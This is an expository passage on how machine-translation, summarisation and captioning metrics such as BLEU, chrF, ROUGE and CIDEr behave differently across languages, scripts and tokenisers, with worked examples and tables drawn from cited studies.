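Goyal and colleagues nevertheless compare scores across target languages, and conclude that their translation model does much worse from English than into it. Their comparisons are more reliable when the target languages, and therefore the references, are the same. The model averages 22.4 from Romance languages into Germanic ones, but only 8.8 from Turkic languages into the same Germanic ones, which is good evidence that it translates poorly from Turkic languages. It averages 23.5 from Germanic languages into Romance ones and 6.2 from Germanic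 languages into Turkic ones. That gap is probably too large to come from the metric alone, but its size is uncertain because the references are in different languages.

### What a shared tokeniser leaves unequal

The same list of pieces can split words more finely in one language than in another. If it contains few long pieces for Lao, a Lao word may be split into five pieces while its English equivalent stays whole. When the system gets the end of the Lao word wrong, the other pieces still match. Goyal and colleagues themselves warn that finer tokens can artificially raise a score, and they hope later versions of spBLEU will treat low-resource languages more fairly.

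Short pieces also change what the longer n-grams measure. In English, four consecutive pieces may cover four words, so a matching 4-gram shows that the system put those words in the right order. In a language whose words the tokeniser breaks into fragments, four pieces may barely cover one word, and a match may show only that the system spelled it correctly. Researchers have since measured how spBLEU scores differ between languages for translations of similar quality.

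Languages also differ in how freely they order words. Turkish speakers can say "Evlerinizden geldim" or, with a different emphasis, "Geldim evlerinizden". If one is the output and the other the reference, both words match (ignoring capital letters) but the only word pair does not, so the BLEU score with n-grams up to 2 is zero. Splitting the words into seven morphemes raises the score to 0.91, because only the pair that spans the two words fails to match. Smaller pieces reduce the penalty for a harmless change of order but don't remove it, and English allows fewer such changes.

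The larger difficulty is that BLEU usually compares the output with only one of very many possible translations. In *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013) developed a compact notation that let translators write down millions of alternatives. The resulting collection, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), has more than 15 million Czech translations of 50 English sentences. That is an average of about 300,000 per sentence, although the number varies greatly. A system could produce any of these translations and still score badly against another.

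Adding references can raise a score considerably. Post found that the same Finnish output scored 22.0 with one reference and 25.3 with two. If a typical sentence can be translated in more ways into Czech than into English, a system translating into Czech will match a single reference less often than an equally good system translating into English. No tokeniser could correct for this difference. The Czech collection doesn't show whether the difference exists, because it has no English counterpart.

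BLEU scores also depend on how translators produce the reference translations. Some translators wrote Mirzakhalov and colleagues' news references by editing Google Translate's output. This may explain why Google Translate scored 48.5 from English into Uzbek but 32.4 in the other direction, the reverse of the usual pattern.

### BLEU in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use BLEU widely, though with more reservations than before. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) says BLEU has been the standard metric for over two decades and that nearly all translation papers reported it as their main result until recently. That long record is one reason to keep reporting it. *MorphTok* (2025), a study of tokenisers for Indian languages, says BLEU is not completely reliable for languages with complex word forms and supplements it with expert ratings of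 100 sentences. SacreBLEU and other software, including Lightning AI's *Sacre BLEU Score*, now offer the spBLEU tokeniser and a successor based on FLORES-200.

Averages over target languages remain common. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) compares language models that divide their input text in different ways, and averages their BLEU scores for translation from English into ten Asian languages. A model using MYTE averages 14.8, and one using the more common byte-pair encoding averages 13.4. MYTE is ahead in eight of the ten languages, but its average lead is small because it is far behind in Chinese (18.4 against 30.2) and Vietnamese.

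In Lao, MYTE's score is almost five times as high, at 3.9 compared with 0.8, but this adds only 0.3 points to its lead in the average, while the Chinese result subtracts 1.2. A BLEU point counts the same in Lao as in Chinese, so a large relative improvement in a language with low scores hardly affects which model has the higher average.

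## chrF and the effect of writing systems

BLEU gives no credit for a word with the right stem and the wrong ending, which greatly lowers scores for languages with long words. Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015 as an alternative that compares characters instead of words. It needs neither a tokeniser nor training on human ratings, so researchers often use it for languages that lack both. But characters, like words, carry different amounts of meaning in different languages.

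### How to calculate chrF

The program removes the spaces from the output and the reference and counts the character n-grams of each length from one to six. The 3-grams in "house" are "hou", "ous" and "use". The program then calculates precision and recall for each length, averages the six precisions into P and the six recalls into R, and combines them:

chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The parameter β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. Popović (2016), in *CHRF deconstructed*, tried 11 values from 1/6 to 6 and found that β = 2 agreed best with human rankings of translations. At this value, recall has twice the weight of precision, so an output loses more for omitting text than for adding text of the same length.

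Hugging Face's documentation gives β = 2 as the default. Popović's *Source code for nltk.translate.chrf_score* gives a default of 3 for NLTK, a Python library, so the same translation can get slightly different scores from the two programs.

A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and word pairs, so it averages eight precisions and eight recalls instead of six of each. *CHRF++* (Popović, 2017) reports submitting only plain chrF for Chinese to that year's WMT metrics comparison, because it is unclear what counts as a Chinese word.

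### The English and Turkish mistake again

In the earlier example, a system wrote "house" instead of "houses" in both languages and scored 0.77 in English but zero in Turkish when BLEU counted words. Counting characters gives the Turkish output credit for the rest of the word. The English output has 18 of the reference's 19 letters, and the Turkish output has 15 of 18 because the plural ending *-ler* has three letters. Every letter in both outputs matches, so precision is 1 in both languages, while recall is 0.95 in English and 0.83 in Turkish.

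| Score | English | Turkish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters only | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| chrF | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| chrF++ | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The gap with single characters comes entirely from spelling. If Turkish wrote its plural with one letter, the Turkish score would be 0.95, although the mistake would be just as serious.

Longer n-grams widen the gap because leaving out *-ler* from the middle of the Turkish text creates sequences such as "vini" that are not in the reference. The missing English "s" is the last letter, so leaving it out creates no new sequences. This effect depends partly on the example. If the sentence is "I came from your houses today" (*Bugün evlerinizden geldim*), the "s" is no longer at the end, and the chrF scores are 0.84 for English and 0.74 for Turkish.

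chrF++ brings back some of BLEU's problem, because it also counts whole words and word pairs.

### Agreement with human judgments

Popović compared chrF with a score that applies the same formula to words, using human rankings from the WMT conferences of 2014 and 2015. For translation into English, the average Kendall's tau for individual sentences was 0.38 for chrF and 0.32 for the word score. For translation from English into French, German, Czech, Russian, Hindi and Finnish, it was 0.35 for chrF and 0.28 for the word score. This means that, for translation from English, chrF ordered about 68% of pairs of translations as people did, compared with 64% for the word score.

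chrF's advantage over word scores seems to come mainly from good translations. Popović looked at about 200 English sentences translated into Serbian. Among translations that people rated 5 out of 5, the word scores had a standard deviation of 25 points and the chrF scores only 8. Among those rated 1, both scores varied little, and by about the same amount. A good translation may use a different but acceptable form of a word, which the word score counts as completely wrong. Popović calls this experiment preliminary because the samples were small.

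Her 2017 study used direct ratings of quality instead of rankings. The average correlation with these ratings was 0.53 for the word score, 0.57 for chrF and 0.59 for chrF++. The only target languages were English and Russian, so the study provides little evidence about agglutinative languages.

Learned metrics have since overtaken chrF where they work well. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that chrF++ agreed less with human judgments than the learned metrics MetricX and COMET did, even though neither had been fine-tuned on Esperanto. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of translation metrics, still includes chrF because it remains widely used. The study applies chrF to Chinese and chrF++ to German and Korean, so its Chinese scores come from a different formula than its German and Korean scores.

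Learned metrics can also fail in languages with little training data. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai because the other metrics disagreed so much in these languages. For Bhojpuri, scores from a GPT-4.1-based judge and the learned metric xComet had a correlation of −0.01.

These studies support using chrF to compare translations into the same language. They don't test whether a chrF of 50 in Finnish means the same as 50 in English.

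### How much a character is worth

Languages need different numbers of characters to express the same thing. Bapna, Caswell and colleagues (2022), in *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, give the example of "I have a cat who is lazy", which is *Qitsuuteqarpunga eqiasuttuuvoq* in Kalaallisut, the main language of Greenland. The Kalaallisut sentence has two words instead of seven but 29 letters instead of 18, so one wrong letter is about 3% of it, compared with 6% of the English sentence. Bapna and colleagues also suspect that the many doubled letters in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, inflate its chrF scores, since a correct doubled letter counts twice.

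Letters can also match by coincidence. If a system writes "I have a car" instead of "I have a cat", eight of the nine letters are right, although "ca" means nothing by itself. In Chinese, the two sentences are 我有一辆车 and 我有一只猫. Both the noun and the measure word before it differ, so only three of the five characters match. Bapna and colleagues point out that chrF works much like BLEU for Chinese, since a Chinese character often stands for a whole word or a meaningful part of one.

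The number of different characters in a script also affects chrF. An alphabet with 26 letters has 676 possible pairs, while a script with 3,000 characters has nine million. Two unrelated texts will therefore share far fewer character pairs in Chinese than in English.

Some scripts don't write every vowel. Arabic normally omits short vowels, so *kutub* (books) is written with only three letters, k-t-b, and one wrong letter is a third of the word. In Hindi, a consonant letter includes the vowel "a" unless another mark changes it, so that vowel needs no character of its own.

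The program may also count characters differently from a reader. It counts code points, the numbered units that the Unicode standard uses to store text. The Hindi word किताब (*kitāb*, book) looks like three signs but has five code points, because its two vowel marks are counted separately. *grapheme-kit* (Nisfer, Kavindya and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.6 visible signs per code point in Telugu, Burmese and Tamil and 1.0 in French. A sequence of six code points therefore covers six French letters but only three or four Telugu signs.

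Nisfer and colleagues had a text-recognition program read images of sentences in 12 languages and scored the results with chrF++, once by code points and once by visible signs. Tamil scored 74.1 by code points and 99.0 by signs, and Sinhala 86.5 and 98.9, while Hindi rose by 0.1 and French stayed at 98.5. Grouping code points into signs probably isn't the main reason for the Tamil rise, because the share of wrong characters fell ninefold, from 5.5% to 0.6%, and a Tamil sign contains only a few code points. The software also standardises the spelling of Tamil and Sinhala, whose signs can have more than one encoding, before scoring. If that explains most of the rise, ordinary chrF++ can deduct about 25 points for differences that a Tamil reader would hardly see.

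Counting visible signs is not clearly fairer in other respects. When Nisfer and colleagues deleted a whole sign from correct sentences, the two versions of chrF differed by only 0.1 points on average. When they changed a vowel, the version that counts signs gave a score 0.6 points lower than the other.

### BLEU and chrF in 26 languages

Bapna and colleagues at Google wanted to extend machine translation to more than a thousand languages. Human translators translated the same 1,200 English sentences into 38 languages with little translation data. The team published BLEU and chrF scores for translation from English into 26 languages, and some of these languages have almost the same chrF score but very different BLEU scores.

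| Language | BLEU | chrF | Converted chrF | Converted chrF ÷ BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 3.8 | 40.1 | 15.1 | 4.0 |
| Kalaallisut | 5.3 | 40.6 | 15.5 | 2.9 |
| Assamese | 9.6 | 40.6 | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| Ewe | 11.9 | 40.5 | 15.4 | 1.3 |
| Dogri | 15.3 | 40.7 | 15.5 | 1.0 |
| Tigrinya | 3.7 | 22.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The converted score is 0.75 × chrF − 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.75 × chrF − 15 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Bapna and colleagues based this formula on the languages in their sample with fewer word endings, so that the ratio of the converted score to BLEU would be about 1 for those languages. They call the formula very simplistic and use it only to find languages that the two metrics treat differently. The highest ratios tend to belong to languages with long or complex words, as one would expect if BLEU underrates them.

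The formula is unsuitable for converting chrF scores to BLEU. It gives zero at a chrF of 20, and when scores are low, a small difference greatly changes the ratio of the converted score to BLEU. For Tigrinya, the converted score is about two points below BLEU, and the ratio is 0.4. For Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, the gap is also about two points, with a converted score of 26.2 and a BLEU of 24.2, but the ratio is 1.1.

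Bapna and colleagues could not explain the low Tigrinya scores, since people rated the translations very highly and native speakers approved the references. The writing system may be part of the reason. Tigrinya uses the Ethiopic script, in which a consonant and its vowel usually form one character with a single code point. The greeting *selam* has five Latin letters but only three Ethiopic characters. Tigrinya often marks grammar by changing the vowels inside a word, and each changed vowel makes the whole character fail to match, even if the consonant is correct.

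The same idea could help explain their other puzzle, the high chrF of Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, which scored 45.5 with a BLEU of only 5.4. Dhivehi script gives vowels their own marks, so a syllable typically has at least two code points, and a system that gets the consonant right but the vowel wrong still gets partial credit. One could test both guesses by converting the outputs and references into Latin letters and scoring them again.

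In *LingBench++*, Lian, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate ten sentences in each of about 200 languages. Its chrF scores were lower for the Ethiopic and Tifinagh scripts, but the languages that use them also tend to have little training data, so comparing average scores by script is not enough to separate the effect of the script from that of scarce data.

Equal chrF scores in the table also don't show that the translations are equally good. Many outputs meant to be in Dogri were in misspelled or ungrammatical Hindi, a closely related language that shares many of the same letter sequences. Nigerian Pidgin, which is close to English, scored around 60 on chrF, but human raters judged 20% of the translations to be nonsense or in the wrong language, and native speakers called them unusable. Bapna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in Bhojpuri, one of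 the two languages for which the WMT25 organisers fell back on chrF++. A chrF of 40 may therefore overstate translation quality in a language that is similar to a more widely spoken one.

### The score floor

Two unrelated English sentences usually share many letters and some longer sequences, such as "the" and "ing", so their chrF is well above zero. The score floor is the score outputs get when paired with unrelated references. It is similar to the chance level of a multiple-choice test, except that a system can easily score below it.

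Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages*, measured the chrF++ floor by pairing reference translations with the wrong sentences. They used 68 sentences of literary prose that exist in English and in Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt, four languages of Russia distantly related to Finnish. The floor was 11.5 for English and between 9.3 and 10.8 for the Uralic languages.

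They then tested ten language models with up to 28 billion parameters. When the models translated from English without any tools, their average scores ranged from 3.4 in Moksha to 5.4 in Udmurt, well below the floor. Of the 40 individual scores, 35 were below 9.3. The best was 12.0, for Qwen3.8-27B in Udmurt.

An output can score below the floor if it isn't ordinary text in the right language. Without tools, 11% of the outputs were in the wrong language, 13% were stuck in a loop or far too long, and 4% copied the input. The four languages use the Cyrillic alphabet, so an English output shares almost nothing with the reference except punctuation, while an unrelated Komi sentence still has Komi letters and common endings.

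A score above the floor doesn't mean the translations are usable. A linguist read Qwen3.8-27B's English translations and accepted those that conveyed the content of the reference. In one condition, the model could look up words and grammatical forms with software tools.

| Source language | chrF++ without tools | Accepted, of 68 | chrF++ with tools | Accepted, of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komi-Zyrian | 29.9 | 8 | 40.5 | 23 |
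| Moksha | 22.4 | 1 | 31.6 | 11 |
| Erzya | 20.2 | 0 | 30.9 | 11 |
| Udmurt | 24.5 | 4 | 29.7 | 10 |

The Erzya translations made without tools scored almost nine points above the English floor, but the linguist rejected all of them. The table also shows that chrF++ can work well when the target language and the references stay the same. Four results that either used tools or came from Komi-Zyrian without them scored between 29 and 32 points, and each had 8 to 11 accepted sentences, regardless of the source language. Even so, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen base none of their conclusions on chrF++, because their only English reference is a free literary translation and the score mainly rewards similar wording.

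The floor has to be measured separately for each test and metric. Longer sentences, for example, share more letter sequences by chance. Plain chrF should also have a higher floor than chrF++, because unrelated sentences share few words and almost no word pairs. If they shared no words, a chrF++ floor of 11.5 would correspond to a chrF floor of about 15.

### What subtracting the floor corrects

Subtracting the floor gives the scores a more comparable zero point. An English score of 11.5 and an Erzya score of around 10 both mean that the output resembles the reference no more than an unrelated sentence does, so both become about zero after subtraction.

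*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used a different baseline, the chrF++ score of an output that copies the source sentence. It tested 12 models on 21 invented languages. Some, such as Interlingua, take their words from natural languages, while others, such as Klingon, have a made-up vocabulary. Copying an English sentence scores higher when the target language has many similar words.

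When translating from English, ten open-weight models averaged 21.3 in the languages with borrowed vocabulary and 9.2 in the others. After Jeong and colleagues subtracted the baseline, the averages were 5.9 and −1.8. The gap shrank from 12.1 points to 7.7, so similarity to English accounted for about a third of the original gap. The rest may reflect a real difference in ability, but the calculation does not rule out that points are easier to earn in one group than in the other.

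For the Uralic test, the correction makes even less difference. The English floor is at most 2.2 points above the others, so subtracting the floors changes a comparison with English by at most 2.2 points. Yet the singular "house" in the earlier example lowered the chrF++ score by 9 points in English and 39 in Turkish. If the floors are 11.5 in English and 10 in Turkish, rescaling each score as 100 × (score − floor)/(100 − floor) gives about 90 and 57, which widens the gap from 30 points to 33.

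This rescaling fixes two points on the scale, the floor at 0 and an exact copy of the reference at 100. Good translations score in between, since a translator could have chosen different words from the reference. If excellent translations typically scored 70 in one language and 55 in another, the scores would not be comparable even if both languages had the same floor and maximum.

Measures of improvement have the same weakness. Jeong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on translations and divided its gain by the difference between the maximum score and its starting score. With about a million tokens of training text, its score rose from 7.9 to 56.5 in Klingon and from 58.3 to 70.8 in Interlingua. If the maximum is 100, these gains are 53% and 30% of what was possible. The calculation adjusts for Interlingua's higher starting score, but it assumes that 100 is equally attainable in both languages.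 Aligning the middle of the scale would require translations in each language that people had judged equally good.

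## ROUGE for summaries in different languages

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, is the most common automatic score for summaries. Like BLEU, it counts the words and phrases that a model's output shares with a reference, here a summary written by a person, often a journalist.

### ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L

ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs. Lin's original score was recall, but current programs also report precision and F1.

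ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* compares the output "My name is John" with the reference "Is your name John". Three of the four words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.75, but no two adjacent words do, so ROUGE-2 is 0. The longest common subsequence has only two words, such as "name" and "John", because "is" comes after "name" in the output and before it in the reference. Precision and recall are therefore both 2/4, and ROUGE-L is 0.5.

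Word order affects the three scores differently. If the output is *Evlerinizden geldim* and the reference is *Geldim evlerinizden*, the two Turkish word orders from the BLEU example, ROUGE-1 is 1, ROUGE-L is 0.5 and ROUGE-2 is 0.

### Good summaries can choose different facts

A translation has to convey everything in the original, while a summary leaves most of it out, and two good summaries may leave out different things. *XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021) collects about a million BBC articles in 44 languages and uses the bold paragraph at the top of each article as the reference summary. One reference summary is that Yahoo is looking into e-book adverts as a way to increase its earnings. A model might instead write that readers who accept more adverts could get bigger discounts. The article supports both summaries, but they have few words in common.

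Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages*, argue that summaries of a single document do not vary that much in content. Even if they are right, reference summaries may still differ in style between languages, as the BBC's do despite coming from one publisher with a consistent format.

| Language | Words not in the article | Summaries with information not in the article | Length in tokens, compared with the article |
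|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| Bengali | 39% | 27% | 5% |
| French | 35% | 27% | 12% |
| Hindi | 30% | 31% | 7% |
| Spanish | 33% | 43% | 8% |

A model that copies its words from the article can match about 70% of the words in a typical Hindi reference but only 50% in an Arabic one. Some of this difference comes from how words are counted. Arabic attaches "the", "and" and some prepositions to the next word, so a word from the article counts as new when it has a different prefix in the reference. Information that is in the reference but not in the article matters less, since more than three quarters of it consists of details such as first names, job titles and spelled-out acronyms.

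Differences between news sources can be even larger. In an English dataset that uses the highlights of CNN and Daily Mail articles as summaries, 13% of the summary words don't appear in the article, compared with 36% in one that uses articles' first lines. If a multilingual test takes each language from a different newspaper, its scores therefore also reflect differences in the newspapers' styles.

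Even translated references differ in length. In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) had native speakers translate 1,000 English emergency warnings into four languages. The warnings average 269 characters in English and 331 in Greek, but the prompt sets a limit of 300 characters in every language. A Greek output within that limit is therefore shorter than the average reference, which caps its recall.

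### How ROUGE software treats other scripts

Google's *ROUGE score* is a widely used Python package that reproduces the results of Lin's original program. Its default tokeniser keeps only the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9. The documentation for *紅 (kurenai)*, a package that fixes this for Japanese, shows that two identical Japanese texts score 0 with Google's version and 1 when the tokeniser keeps the Japanese characters.

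In *ROUGE score problem*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user compares two Arabic greetings that differ only by the word for "my friend". All four words of the output appear in the five-word reference, so ROUGE-1 should be 0.89, but the program gives 0. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns of the same problem and avoids it by using a multilingual tokeniser.

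OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge* contains a similar rule, which replaces every character outside a permitted set with a space. This also damages text in languages that use accented Latin letters. The French word *été* (summer) becomes "t" and *tôt* (early) becomes "t t", so these unrelated words partly match.

Deleting characters can also make a score too high. A Greek emergency warning might lose everything except the phone number 112. If the reference is also reduced to "112", the program gives a perfect score, however different the full texts were. *Conceptual Text Summarizer* (2017) reports that the original program, which did not support Unicode, gave exaggerated scores to Persian summaries.

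### Stemming and word segmentation

Hasan and colleagues adapted Google's ROUGE program for XL-Sum. According to *multilingual rouge*, a package based on their code, this version removes only punctuation, so it can score text in any script. It also offers stemming, which reduces related word forms to a common stem, and word segmentation, which finds the words in text without spaces. Either option can considerably change the score of the same summary.

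| Output | Reference | Treatment | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog runs | The dogs are running | Whole words | 0.29 |
| The dog runs | The dogs are running | Stemmed | 0.86 |
| 我喜欢猫 (I like cats) | 我喜欢狗 (I like dogs) | Split at spaces | 0 |
| 我喜欢猫 | 我喜欢狗 | Split into words | 0.67 |
| 我喜欢猫 | 我喜欢狗 | Split into characters | 0.75 |

Stemming can reduce the difference in scores between languages, but it can also hide mistakes. In the earlier example, where the summary has "house" instead of "houses", ROUGE-1 is 0.8 in English and 0.5 in Turkish. A stemmer that removes all the endings raises both scores to 1, although the mistake remains.

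The program has stemmers for 18 languages, but only nine of them are among XL-Sum's 44. It has word segmenters for another four of the 44 (Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese) and neither tool for the remaining 31. Scores in the same table can therefore be computed in different ways. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026), for example, reports ROUGE scores computed with stemming for 13 languages, a special tokeniser for Korean and the default tokeniser for Khmer, which does not put spaces between words.

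*mT5 multilingual XLSum rust*, the documentation of a model trained on XL-Sum, lists a ROUGE-1 score of 34.9 in Arabic and 20.0 in Amharic. The model may well be better at Arabic, since XL-Sum has seven times as many articles in Arabic as in Amharic. But the 15-point gap does not show how much better, because the scoring program has a stemmer for Arabic and none for Amharic, and the reference summaries differ.

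### How well ROUGE agrees with readers

*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings in eight languages from four groups. Chinese and Yoruba are isolating languages, whose words usually have one meaningful part. Turkish and Japanese are agglutinative. In fusional languages, a single ending can have several meanings. For example, the *-ó* in the Spanish *habló* marks both the past tense and "he or she". The study treats Spanish and Ukrainian as mildly fusional and Arabic and Hebrew as highly fusional.

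GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro summarised 400 articles per language from XL-Sum or, for Hebrew, HeSum. Ratings in an earlier trial had been too similar, so the researchers damaged a third of the summaries by putting words into their dictionary forms, reordering sentences, swapping names or inserting unrelated sentences. Readers saw the article and rated each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence (grammar and readability) and completeness (how well it captured the main ideas). Three people rated each summary, except in Japanese, which had only one rater.

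The table shows correlations with coherence. The third column of scores uses multilingual BERT's tokeniser, which cuts words into smaller pieces. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations.

| Language | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L, BERT tokeniser | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Japanese | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
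| Yoruba | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Arabic | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Ukrainian | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Hebrew | −0.31 | −0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Even in Turkish, ROUGE-1 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in coherence ratings (0.33 squared). Its correlation with completeness is between 0.08 and 0.15 in every language except Hebrew, where it is −0.23. With about 400 summaries per language, the margin of error on a correlation is roughly 0.1, so the differences between Yoruba, Arabic, Chinese and Ukrainian are too small to interpret.

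The correlations also depend on how the researchers damaged the summaries. Replacing words with their dictionary forms makes a summary less coherent and usually reduces its word matches, which tends to raise the correlation between ROUGE and the readers' judgments. Reordering sentences also reduces coherence but leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged. For Chinese, Japanese and Yoruba, the researchers had no program for finding dictionary forms, so they removed random words and changed conjunctions instead.

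Mondshine and colleagues conclude that n-gram scores agree less well with readers' judgments in fusional languages. Their results for individual languages support this only weakly, since ROUGE-1 does about as well in Arabic as in Chinese or Yoruba. The negative correlation for highly fusional languages comes from Hebrew.

Combining two languages can also distort a correlation. The correlation between chrF and coherence is 0.09 in Arabic and −0.21 in Hebrew, but −0.46 when the study combines them. This can happen if summaries in one language have higher ratings but lower chrF scores than those in the other, even if chrF works equally well in both. Hebrew summaries did have higher average ratings than Arabic ones (3.8 compared with 2.6).

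The Hebrew result is hard to explain. Raters agreed more on coherence in Hebrew than in any other language, so inconsistent ratings are probably not the cause. If the default version of ROUGE deleted Hebrew letters, its scores would mean little, but that would not explain why chrF, which compares characters, also had a negative correlation. The paper reports a standard deviation of 1.1 for the Hebrew coherence ratings, which is impossible with a mean of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 4, where the maximum is about 0.75. The Hebrew raters may therefore have used a different scale, or the paper may contain an error.

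### Other tokenisers and learned metrics

*XL-HeadTags* (2024) introduced the BERT tokeniser for scoring summaries in 104 languages. The tokeniser raises ROUGE-L's correlation in Hebrew from −0.26 to 0.46, but it makes little difference in Arabic and slightly lowers the correlation in Turkish and Chinese. Converting all words to their dictionary forms has a similar effect, with correlations of 0.42 in Hebrew, 0.09 in Arabic and 0.29 in Turkish.

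Mondshine and colleagues recommend moving to neural metrics trained for evaluation, because COMET generally did best when they grouped the languages. Its advantage is less consistent in individual languages. COMET agrees with readers better than ROUGE-L does in Spanish but worse in Turkish, and its correlation with coherence in Yoruba is almost zero. COMET's developers trained it on translations, so a network trained on ratings of summaries might do better. The researchers also used Gemini 1.0 Pro as a judge, and its scores had correlations from −0.10 in Hebrew to 0.23 in Japanese, but current models are far stronger.

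### Why an earlier study found better agreement

Koto and colleagues found much higher correlations in 2021. They had two older models summarise 135 articles in each of eight languages. Raters then judged how much of each summary's information was in the reference (focus) and how much of the reference's information was in the summary (coverage). ROUGE-1's correlation with focus ranged from 0.47 in Russian to 0.88 in German. In the three languages in both studies, it was 0.81 for Turkish, 0.80 for Chinese and 0.53 for Spanish.

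This is probably mainly because Koto's raters compared each output with the reference, while Mondshine's compared it with the article. An accurate summary that chooses different facts from the reference gets a low rating from Koto's raters and a low ROUGE score, so the rating and the score agree. Mondshine's raters could give the same summary full marks. ROUGE therefore seems to be a reasonable measure of how much information two summaries share, but a poor one of a summary's quality.

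Some of the variation between languages in Koto's results may come from the raters. Their agreement on focus was 0.78 in German and 0.47 in English, while ROUGE-1's correlation with their ratings was 0.88 in German and 0.61 in English. Koto and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings make a metric look worse. The articles also came from different datasets, including CNN and the Daily Mail for English and a separate collection for Chinese.

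Koto and colleagues recommend replacing ROUGE with BERTScore, which compares words using a neural network's numerical representations, so synonyms can receive credit. BERTScore's best version had average correlations of 0.72 with focus and 0.77 with coverage, compared with 0.68 and 0.72 for ROUGE-1.

### Different scales and different validity

ROUGE scores can mislead across languages in two ways. ROUGE may track quality well within each language but on different scales, so that equally good summaries might score 40 in one language and 25 in another. It may also track quality in some languages but not in others, which is a difference in validity.

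The differences between languages in the *CrisiLangs* results look mostly like differences in scale. Gonella and colleagues trained a model to write the warnings and varied its temperature, which controls how varied the wording is. Without safety guidelines in the prompt, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised ROUGE-L from 0.31 to 0.39 in English and from 0.22 to 0.28 in Bulgarian. Native speakers also preferred low-temperature messages in all five languages, although each language had only one judge. ROUGE-L therefore changed in the same direction as the judges' preferences in both English and Bulgarian, but the best Bulgarian score is below the worst English one. The Bulgarian messages may also be somewhat worse, but Gonella and colleagues warn against treating score differences between languages as a ranking of quality.

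If ROUGE scores differ between languages only in scale, rescaling can help. One method converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the language's average. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the summaries or the correlation with human ratings within a language, so it cannot fix a score that measures summary quality poorly.

With z-scores for both ROUGE and quality, a straight-line prediction of quality is

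predicted quality = r × ROUGE z-score

where r is the correlation between them. Using Mondshine's results, a summary one standard deviation above average on ROUGE-1 should be 0.33 standard deviations above average in coherence in Turkish, 0.09 above in Chinese and 0.31 below in Hebrew. All three summaries have the same z-score. Reversing the sign of the Hebrew scores would make the correlation positive, but only by treating a summary as better the less it resembles the reference. Changing the tokeniser is a more sensible remedy because it changes what counts as a match.

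These correlations are for individual summaries. Averaging over hundreds of summaries removes much of the noise, so ROUGE may still rank models correctly in a language where it is a poor measure of any single summary's quality. Each study used only two models per language, which is too few to test this.

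## Image captions written separately in each language

*Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal et al., 2022) contains captions of the same 3,600 photographs in 36 languages. One photograph shows a row of old racing cars in the Porsche museum in Stuttgart. An English speaker described a vintage sports car in a showroom with many others, a Spanish speaker mentioned a small silver car with the number 42, and a Romanian speaker took the cars for toys on a white shelf. An accurate caption from a model could share many words with one of these descriptions and almost none with another.

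Every language gets the same pictures, but the reference captions differ in content, as on a localised test. The usual metrics add a second problem because they count the words that a model's caption shares with those references.

### How to calculate CIDEr

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed a metric for how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe a picture. Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, it gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones. The weight of an n-gram in a caption is

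(its count ÷ all n-grams in the caption) × ln(number of images ÷ number of images with the n-gram in their references)

In a test of 3,600 images, the logarithm is ln(3,600/1,800) ≈ 0.7 for a word that occurs in the captions of 1,800 images and ln(3,600/36) ≈ 4.6 for one that occurs in the captions of 36. It is close to zero for "a", from which readers learn almost nothing about a picture.

The program then compares the output's weights with those of each reference using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the captions share no n-grams. It does this separately for n-grams of one, two, three and four words, averages each result over the references, and takes the mean of the four scores.

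Most researchers use a variant called CIDEr-D, which Vedantam and colleagues designed to be harder to game. It limits the credit for repeated words and multiplies the score by 10. It also multiplies each comparison by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between output and reference. A ten-word output therefore loses 39% of its score against a 16-word reference.

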